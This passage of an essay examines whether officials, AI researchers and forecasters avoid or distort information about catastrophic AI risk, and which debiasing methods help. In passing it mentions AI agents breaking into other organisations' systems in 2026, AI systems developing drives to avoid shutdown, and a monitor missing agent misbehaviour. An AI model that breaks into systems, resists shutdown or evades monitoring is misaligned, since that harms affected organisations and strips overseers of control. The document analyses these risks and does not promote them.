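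The Brazilian researchers also tested whether evidence changes policy. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came, even though they could have been networking or attending other sessions. Some of those who didn't come never got the invitation because their contact details were out of date, so we can't count them all as avoiding information. Up to two years later, 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points.

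That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the mayors heard good news about a cheap policy that brings in money. A warning that calls for years of expensive precautions would be much harder to act on.

### When the figures are political

In late 2014, 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of those in office, took part in experiments on reading figures. One table gave the number of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and councillors had to work out the percentages satisfied themselves (84% at the better school and 75% at the other). A similar table covered road maintenance. When the providers were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one, whatever their politics.

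Labelling one provider public and the other private changed how often Danish councillors chose the right answer, because Danish parties disagree about who should run public services. Councillors whose views best fitted the right answer chose it 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views it most contradicted. Ordinary Danes showed a bias of about the same size.

More evidence didn't make councillors less biased. In a third experiment, on rehabilitation clinics, they saw figures for one, three or five kinds of injury, all favouring the same clinic. When the private clinic did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one kind of injury to 50 with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public clinic did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. Most of the growth came from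 councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often when they had more evidence.

Councillors became more biased when they had to justify their answers. In a similar test on care for the elderly, with 889 councillors, the share choosing the correct answer ranged from 57% of those who liked it least to 92% of those who liked it most. When councillors had to write an argument that would persuade someone who disagreed, the range widened to between 44% and 98%. Among the public, the same request seemed to reduce the bias, though less clearly. The bias grew only among councillors who had been in office for years, not among those recently elected. The experienced councillors may have had more practice at defending a position, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact.

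Tappin and colleagues' objection, that a sceptical reader may have different prior beliefs, is weaker here because councillors were asked which provider did better in the table, and their general views of private schools have no bearing on that. Some may still have answered the question they cared about instead, particularly as a wrong answer had no consequences.

The Danish and Brazilian results are compatible. Few politicians are committed to opposing reminder letters, whereas many Danish councillors had taken a side on private provision. Officials seem fairly open to evidence about how to reach a goal they already have, and much less open to evidence that threatens a position they have defended in public.

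### Why prevention wins few votes

A patient who takes a test gets most of the benefit herself, but a politician who spends public money to prevent a disaster loses political support now, and the benefit may go to a successor. In a hypothetical town with a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, a mayor who spends nothing on defences has a 96% chance of getting through a four-year term without one. Voters won't notice that the town has no flood wall, though they would have noticed the taxes to build it.

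In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An official facing such voters might fully understand a danger and still neglect it, so neglect alone isn't evidence of bias.

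Human extinction is the extreme case for electoral accountability, because no voters would be left to punish officials who ignored the warnings. Only voters who already took the danger seriously could reward an official for preventing it.

Elections don't seem to explain everything. Brazilian mayors who couldn't run again were about as likely as others to attend the session and to adopt the letters. But the letters could raise money within a single term, so this doesn't show how these mayors would respond to a slow or unlikely danger.

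Doubt gives officials another reason to wait. In the moral wiggle room experiments, people who didn't know whether their choice hurt anyone found it easier to be selfish. Similarly, an official can point out that even the AI companies could not tell the New York City Council how big the risk was. But doubt can also lead people to seek more evidence. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to transfers and 5.7 points more to research. An official who says that too little is known about AI risk should be willing to pay for research on it.

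### What American local officials thought of AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, each of about 500 elected county, city and township officials. The first was in 2022 and the second in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%.

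Those changes don't look like a refusal to hear bad news, but they also don't show how carefully officials weighed it, because ChatGPT brought many headlines as well as evidence. More than half (52%) said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little practical reason to find out more.

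Republicans and Democrats expected broadly similar benefits and harms from AI, but Republicans were less likely to support regulation (68% versus 84% in 2023), though the gap had been wider the year before. If the Danish results carry over, the parties' agreement about benefits and harms is valuable and could be lost, because once a party's leaders have taken a position on whether AI is dangerous, its politicians may begin to misread test results that contradict that position.

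The surveys are now dated because they came before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Officials most often expected harm from surveillance and misinformation. Local officials also don't decide whether a country slows AI development.

### "We can't pause"

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a halt to AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters". Senator Bernie Sanders had heard much the same warnings as Bessent, but *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) notes that Sanders had called for an immediate pause the week before, arguing that companies that admit to losing control of a technology shouldn't be allowed to advance it.

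Bessent is not denying that AI is dangerous. In September he and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed rogue AI agents and the use of AI in biological attacks, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. President Trump came much closer to denial when he called warnings of AI doom a hoax.

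Bessent does rank the danger below another one. In June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Whether that ranking makes information about catastrophe useless depends on how far apart he puts the two. Let r be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and f the fraction of that risk a pause would remove. Let c be the harm from losing the lead, as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. In this simple model, pausing is better if

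r × f > c

Suppose that an American pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, because China would carry on, and that losing the lead would be 2% as bad as a catastrophe. Pausing then makes sense if the chance of catastrophe without a pause is above 20%. A test result that raised that chance from 5% to 30% should change the decision, so a person with these views should want to see it. But if losing the lead were at least 10% as bad as a catastrophe, pausing wouldn't be better even if catastrophe were otherwise certain. Safety tests then couldn't change the decision about a pause, although they could still help the government decide what to require before a model's release.

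Taken literally, "nothing else matters" is close to the second position. But politicians exaggerate, and Bessent's work on the incident channel suggests he thinks some other things matter.

### The case that he is right

In April, Bessent put the American lead over China in AI at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. If he was right and China kept going, a one-year American pause would put the United States behind. He also said that Chinese models could be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lacked guardrails. If so, an American pause would remove little of the danger (a small f). Lawder's (2026) *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he told CNBC in May that the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. Someone who accepted all this could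 take the risk of catastrophe very seriously and still oppose a unilateral pause.

The claim that China won't pause is the weak point, because China's decision depends partly on what the United States offers. A joint pause would remove more of the risk and wouldn't have to weaken either side's position, so it could be worthwhile even if r were low. An official who rejects a pause only because of China should therefore want to find out whether China would accept one. Trump said in September that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. The dialogue that Bessent described in November involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The two men may have good reasons, such as the difficulty of checking that a rival has stopped. They may also think catastrophe is unlikely, or prefer to win.

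Bessent's other comments fit less neatly. In October, when an interviewer asked him about AI executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." But if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the American lead would shrink just as it would under a government pause. He may only have been calling the executives' bluff. He also complained of "alarmism without solutions", which Witte's model would predict from someone facing a threat with no workable response. The complaint is also fair, since several of the people issuing the warnings admitted they had no complete solution.

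### What would count as avoidance

None of this shows that Bessent or his colleagues avoid information about catastrophic risk. A clearer sign would be if an official turned down a free briefing on whether AI systems can escape human control but accepted one on China's progress, since an official who was just busy would be more likely to skip both. Cutting the budget for testing models would also be suspicious, especially if the government was spending more on AI overall. Even then, one would need to check whether another agency had taken over the work.

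Mandatory incident reporting would make information avoidance harder, because it commits a government to hearing bad news before it knows what the news will be. It would also make the channel with China more useful, since the US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't disclosed. Companies' own promises were not yet a substitute. In September OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, as its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, acknowledged to Axios.

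A government can collect reports and ignore them, so it also matters whether anything in them could change its mind. Bessent could show that his position depends on evidence by saying in advance what test result, or what offer from China, would lead him to support a pause.

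## Do AI researchers underrate the risk, or does bias push some of them to overrate it?

Officials often ask the people who build and study AI how dangerous it is, and their answers differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two well-known computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. They can't both be close to what the evidence supports, but the gap alone doesn't show which of them, if either, is biased.

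### What researchers say when asked

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. They ask AI researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5% in 2022, according to a prediction-market page on Mantic (2024), and about 5% again in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Answers varied widely, with roughly 40% of respondents putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 wave should be out soon. People betting on those results still seemed to be waiting in March 2026.

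Researchers' answers depend on how the question is worded. Across similar questions in the AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate ranged from 9% to 19.4%, according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*. Wording affects the general public's answers far more. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion from 2023, cites a survey in which people put the risk of extinction at 5% when asked for a percentage and at 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, whereas most people are familiar with long odds from lotteries. Researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may vary less with wording, but their median of 5% is still a rough figure.

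Critics also object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven complained that the scenarios don't make clear what the AI could do or when. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern.

Asking researchers about their worries instead of probabilities gives a different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024 that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

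The two surveys are compatible because respondents to one estimated how likely a catastrophe was, while respondents to the other picked their greatest worry. The 3.4% is the share who picked extinction, not the share who think it is possible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues did find some patterns that bias could explain. Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Of all the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Career choice or better knowledge could also explain that gap, as with the experts Brauner and colleagues surveyed. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, so the respondents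 may not be typical.

*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community saw AI as a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and the information technology sector. These respondents were experts on AI risk and answered different questions, so the result doesn't show that researchers in general have grown more worried.

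### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

Many of Field's respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) It is the idea that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power and avoiding shutdown, because a system can't achieve much once it is switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

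That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and it doesn't show that sceptics are avoiding anything. Some may have avoided the literature because it was unpleasant. Others may have had no interest in it, or looked at the basic argument, found it weak and read no further. Concern could also come before the reading, since someone already worried about AI has more reason to read about it.

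The correlation could also come from the mix of people in the sample. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with the term, that alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing the term made little difference to what anyone else believed.

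People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. When Field described part of the idea in plain words, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also tested whether reading about the danger changed people's minds. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a vivid account of the near future and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed their views. If sceptics doubted the risk only because they hadn't met the arguments, one would expect some of them to change their minds. But the texts were short, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, after the texts, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

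### Forecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. They included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

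About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been especially interested in existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project that tried to find out why people disagreed about the risk. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

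Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so these sceptics had not avoided the case for alarm. Either side may still have judged the arguments unfairly. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about researchers in general.

AI experts and superforecasters disagree less on the institute's later panel. When it launched in 2025, they made similar predictions about AI progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best people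 at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters on this panel put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, at 70%. The experts put it at 62% and the public at 35%.

### Wrong about abilities, or wrong about danger?

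Researchers can already score some of the 2022 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions, including four on AI's performance in tests. On those four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

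Some later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best AI score on a set of extremely hard maths problems was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, another test, was 20 percentage points too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

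The tournament's results on climate technology suggest that these misses could reflect a general tendency to expect more or less change, rather than wishful thinking about dangerous AI. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

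Being wrong about what AI can do is also different from being wrong about how dangerous it is. In a simple version with only two scenarios,

overall risk = chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid + chance of slow progress × risk if slow

Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If she then becomes certain that progress will be rapid, her estimate rises less than threefold, to 10%. The two groups in the eight-week project ended up more than 150 times apart, so an error of this kind could explain only a small part of their disagreement.

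The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

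In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so a good short-term record doesn't settle who is right about extinction. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to trust their timelines less, but it doesn't show that they would underestimate the danger if they had the timelines right.

### The case that worried people overrate the risk

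People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a much stronger reason to work on AI safety than people who think the idea is silly. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit of leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who expect very powerful AI to be far away are less likely to become safety leaders.

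If the most worried researchers choose to work on safety, this can distort a field's opinion even if every member is honest. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, and 1,000 researchers make honest errors in both directions. Of these, 500 say 1%, 400 say 5% and 100 say 25%, which averages 5%. If the 100 most worried researchers go into safety work and nobody else does, the safety researchers will all say 25%. Everyone else will average 2.8%, which is too low. An official who consulted only one group would get the wrong answer.

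A researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety, and whose friends and employer all think the problem urgent, has a lot to lose by deciding that it isn't. A participant in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued that safety workers have a huge financial and status incentive to inflate the danger. Another replied that AI safety would be a poor choice of career for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous. That is a good reason to doubt that people enter the field for money, but a weaker reason to doubt that incentives affect people already in it. As someone answered, their job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

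Believing that the risk is high can also give life meaning. A commenter on the eight-week project observed that if safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history. The same commenter argued that superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%, so the pressures on the two groups are unequal.

The most direct evidence of overestimation comes from the tournament, where people with strong concerns about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. Karger and colleagues consider this consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them.

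The first finding can also be explained without bias. If AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, someone who fears it should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimation of others' concern is harder to explain this way. It suggests that worried people misjudged how widely others shared their view, perhaps because they mostly talked to one another, but it doesn't show that the view was wrong.

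Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. A gloomy temperament could cause this, but so could a reasoned belief that governments handle every kind of danger badly, or that AI makes the other dangers worse.

Vivid stories may also inflate estimates. A detailed account of how AI takes over is easy to imagine, but every added step makes it less likely. If a story needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance. The sceptics in the eight-week project distrusted arguments with many steps for similar reasons. The worried group thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If it depends on five safeguards working, with the same odds, then survival has a 33% chance. The two groups disagree about which outcome needs the long chain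 of events, so the arithmetic can't show which group is right. Field's vivid passage had no clear effect on experts, but one short text is a weak test of what years of such stories might do.

Social pressure can also push estimates down. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent recalled feeling uneasy about giving high probabilities in an earlier survey, for fear of making the community look weird. The respondent gave the high figures anyway, but others with the same worry may have lowered theirs.

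### A motive for everyone

A participant in the discussion of the tournament objected that if safety researchers can be accused of inflating the risk for their careers, AI developers can be accused of playing it down for profit. The participant added that one could make the same accusation against people who work on nuclear war or climate change. Self-interest can explain either side's position, so it doesn't help decide which side is right. The same applies to the charge that lab leaders' warnings are marketing.

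A motive is still a reason to look for bias. A developer with shares worth millions probably has a stronger financial motive than a safety researcher on a salary. But a strong motive doesn't always distort a belief, as we saw with the participants who had money at stake on coloured balls.

The arguments themselves are a better guide to what the dispute is about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The models compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. For each conflicting pair, they looked for the premises where the disagreement began. On average, 40% of these premises were about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values.

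LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defensive AI to keep up with harmful AI. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that humanity won't get a second chance after a failure.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and the models had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Their results show that much of the dispute concerns questions that evidence could in principle answer, but don't rule out bias. Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, which leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. People can assume that progress will be gradual because they want to feel safe, or that it will be sudden because they are attached to the cause.

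### Evidence that could separate bias from honest disagreement

Scored forecasts would help most if they covered danger as well as ability. One of the best questions from the eight-week project was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The worried group would become less worried if the answer was no. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, but not to theory. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people again. A sceptic who had promised to change their view after such evidence and didn't would look more like a motivated reasoner, as would a worried participant who ignored years of reassuring tests.

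The institute expected the answer to one of its best questions of this kind to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Measuring beliefs before and after people change employers would be a more direct test of motives. Researchers could ask for anonymous estimates from people applying to labs, universities and safety organisations, and ask again a year or two later. The competing explanations predict different results:

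- If worried people choose safety work, their estimates should be high before they start and stay about the same.
- If the job creates the worry, estimates should rise after people join a safety organisation. If working at a lab creates optimism, estimates should fall after people join one.
- If people learn something important in the job, their estimates should change too, but outsiders who see the same evidence should also change theirs.

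People often change jobs because their views have already begun to change, which would confuse the comparison. A study could reduce this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly got into a safety fellowship with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should have had similar beliefs when they applied, so if their risk estimates later differed, the fellowship would be the likely cause.

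## Which methods reduce these biases in individuals?

*Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (Weinstein and Klein, 2002) reports several methods that did not reliably make people less optimistic about their own risks. In studies first published in 1995, some participants read about the factors that raise a risk, some compared themselves with a person at low risk, and others listed things about themselves that put them in danger. Opposite exercises, such as picturing someone at high risk, often made people more optimistic.

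These studies used the kind of comparison scores that Harris and Hahn later criticised. If part of the apparent optimism came from how the scores were calculated, no leaflet could have removed that part. But Kube and colleagues measured belief updating instead, and their climate videos didn't reduce the bias either.

### Thinking about the choice first

Psychologists have had more success persuading people to accept a test result. In *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (2013), Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd asked people to think about their reasons before deciding. People who had filled in a questionnaire about their motives were more likely to want to know their risk of type 2 diabetes. In a second study, people offered their risk of cardiovascular disease were more likely to accept if they had first listed and rated reasons for wanting or not wanting to know.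 A third study repeated the second, and the exercise helped only when the condition was treatable.

Yang, King and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance*, offered 354 online participants an estimate of their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Beforehand, one group listed three reasons to learn their risk and three reasons not to. The other group wrote a sentence or two about their greatest fear if they ignored the risk, and then about what they could lose by ignoring it. Of those who listed reasons, 23.4% refused the estimate, compared with 12% of those who wrote about ignoring the risk.

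The gap narrows to 22.7% against 14.8% if the analysis includes the 80 people the researchers excluded for writing nonsense. The comparison also favoured the second exercise, because only the first group had to think of reasons not to know. Nobody received a real estimate, so the researchers couldn't see what people would do with one.

A greater sense of control may also reduce information avoidance. Advisory Board (2017), a healthcare research company, cites two 2012 studies by Shepperd and colleagues. Women who had read about causes of breast cancer they could influence were less likely to refuse an estimate of their risk than women who had read about causes they couldn't.

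Linh Vu suggests reducing willful ignorance about harm to others by putting less moral pressure on people. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she argues that moralistic framing threatens people's view of themselves and so gives them a reason not to know. She recommends making the ethical option the default, or encouraging people to feel good about a good deed instead of guilty about a bad one. By analogy, a researcher might ask a manager which safety test to run first instead of asking whether she cares about the public. Vu says the idea about framing still needs systematic testing.

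Getting people to read information does little good if they then explain it away. In a master's thesis, William Meese (2022) found that people who tended to avoid health information were also more likely to disparage it when they received it. He concluded that people substitute one defence for another. Getting the man with the bowel-cancer test to open the envelope might therefore only delay his defensiveness until the next letter, and most of these experiments ended too early to detect that.

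### Self-affirmation

According to self-affirmation theory, people resist bad news partly because it threatens their view of themselves as good and capable. In a typical exercise, someone picks a value, such as friendship, and writes a short essay about why it matters to them. Thinking about a strength in one part of life is supposed to make a threat in another easier to face.

Howell and Shepperd tested self-affirmation in three studies, reported in *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* (2012). Participants completed an online risk calculator for a made-up disease they thought was real, then chose whether to see the result. Those who had done a self-affirmation exercise were less likely to refuse. The exercise also removed the extra reluctance people normally show when a result might require something unpleasant of them or when the disease is untreatable. Listing reasons had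 not helped with untreatable conditions, so self-affirmation looks more promising for dangers without a known remedy.

Later results have been weaker. *Effects of a self-affirmation intervention on responses to bowel cancer screening information* (Travis, Ashley and O'Connor, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 242 British people aged 49, about a year before their first screening invitation. One group wrote about good things they had done, another about their healthy habits and a third about their failings, while a fourth wrote nothing. Everyone then read the standard screening leaflet. The groups did not differ significantly in how anxious they felt, how far they accepted the leaflet or whether they intended to take the test.

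Travis and colleagues combined the two affirmed groups and found that they were less anxious and more willing to be screened than the other two groups combined. But many people in the comparison groups had just written about hurting someone's feelings or receiving criticism, which could have made them more anxious. People who intend to take a test also don't always take it.

Self-affirmation did worse in politics. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, pooled experiments by separate research teams on factual beliefs, conspiracy theories and feelings about the other party. The theory predicts that affirmation helps most among people whose identity is under threat. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate of that extra effect was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. Lyons had asked colleagues for unpublished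 studies, and researchers are more likely to leave failures unpublished, so the pool may have contained too many failures. The published literature contains too few, and Lyons and colleagues point to signs of this in other research on self-affirmation.

The 1998 caffeine experiment suggests that self-affirmation can help people read health warnings with less bias. There is little reason to expect self-affirmation to help someone who has publicly defended a position on AI risk for years, since that person may be more like a political partisan than a coffee drinker.

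### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death-penalty experiment, in which each side had found more fault with the study that contradicted its view. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

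Telling people to be objective made no noticeable difference, just as Spamann's law students did not respond to his reminder to answer as neutral observers. People told to consider the opposite result no longer favoured the study they agreed with, and the two sides didn't move further apart. This is probably because most people think they are already being objective, so they don't change anything when asked to be, while considering the opposite result gives them a specific way to check their judgment.

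A safety researcher who gets a reassuring test result could ask whether she would accept the same sample and scoring method if the test had found a serious danger. Someone alarmed by a result could ask whether they would trust that sample and scoring method if the result had been reassuring.

Thinking of more alternatives isn't always better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people how a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked to list ten ways found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. A reviewer who struggles to think of a tenth way a model could be dangerous might similarly conclude that it is safe.

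### Training with games, videos and classes

Training is meant to change how people think when nobody is there to remind them. Much of it targets confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos that taught people about several biases. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

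In one of the games, the player makes a series of judgements while searching for a missing neighbour. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets feedback on their own mistakes and does practice problems. One lesson is to look for cases that would disprove a rule. Suppose an AI company believes that its AI agent has behaved well whenever its monitor raises no alarm. To test that belief, the company has to look for misbehaviour in the runs without an alarm, because the belief makes no claim about the other runs.

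The tests resembled the training, so participants might not have used the lessons elsewhere. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave the game to graduate business students in Paris and examined how the students handled a case in one of their ordinary classes. The students didn't know that the game and the case were connected.

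The case is modelled on the *Challenger* launch. Each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to enter a race despite a history of engine failures. One graph shows the temperature at each failure, with no apparent pattern. A student who compares it with a second graph, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones, a relative reduction of 19%, although the figure is 29% in some copies of the paper.

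Students in Sellier and colleagues' study were grouped by whether they trained before or after the case, and they chose their own sessions, so assignment was not random. More careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained students did score higher on a short reasoning test, but the training itself could have caused that. To check, the researchers looked only at students who had trained within three days of the case, who should have been much alike. The gap was larger among these 94 students (48.0% against 72.7%), which is evidence against self-selection as the explanation.

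The effect seemed to last. Of the 57 students who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, not significantly more than the 56.8% of those who had trained more recently. But most trained students still made the wrong decision. In an article on PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers acknowledged that this was a single field experiment that needed replication in other areas.

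### A test on national risk analysts

An experiment at a European government conference in 2022 is the closest anyone has come to testing such training on people who judge catastrophic AI risk. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 71 of the experts who prepare one country's assessment of dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The analysts heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through the racing case as a group. Before and after the training, they answered questions on how they would test a hypothesis. A group of master's students did the same.

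The 56 analysts who completed both sets of questions showed less confirmation bias after the training, and so did the students. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risk. But the training didn't remove the bias. Even at their best average score, the analysts showed it on about 35% of the questions.

The experiment had no untrained group, so practice on the first set of questions could explain some of the improvement. The analysts answered the second set straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted or changed how they estimated real risks.

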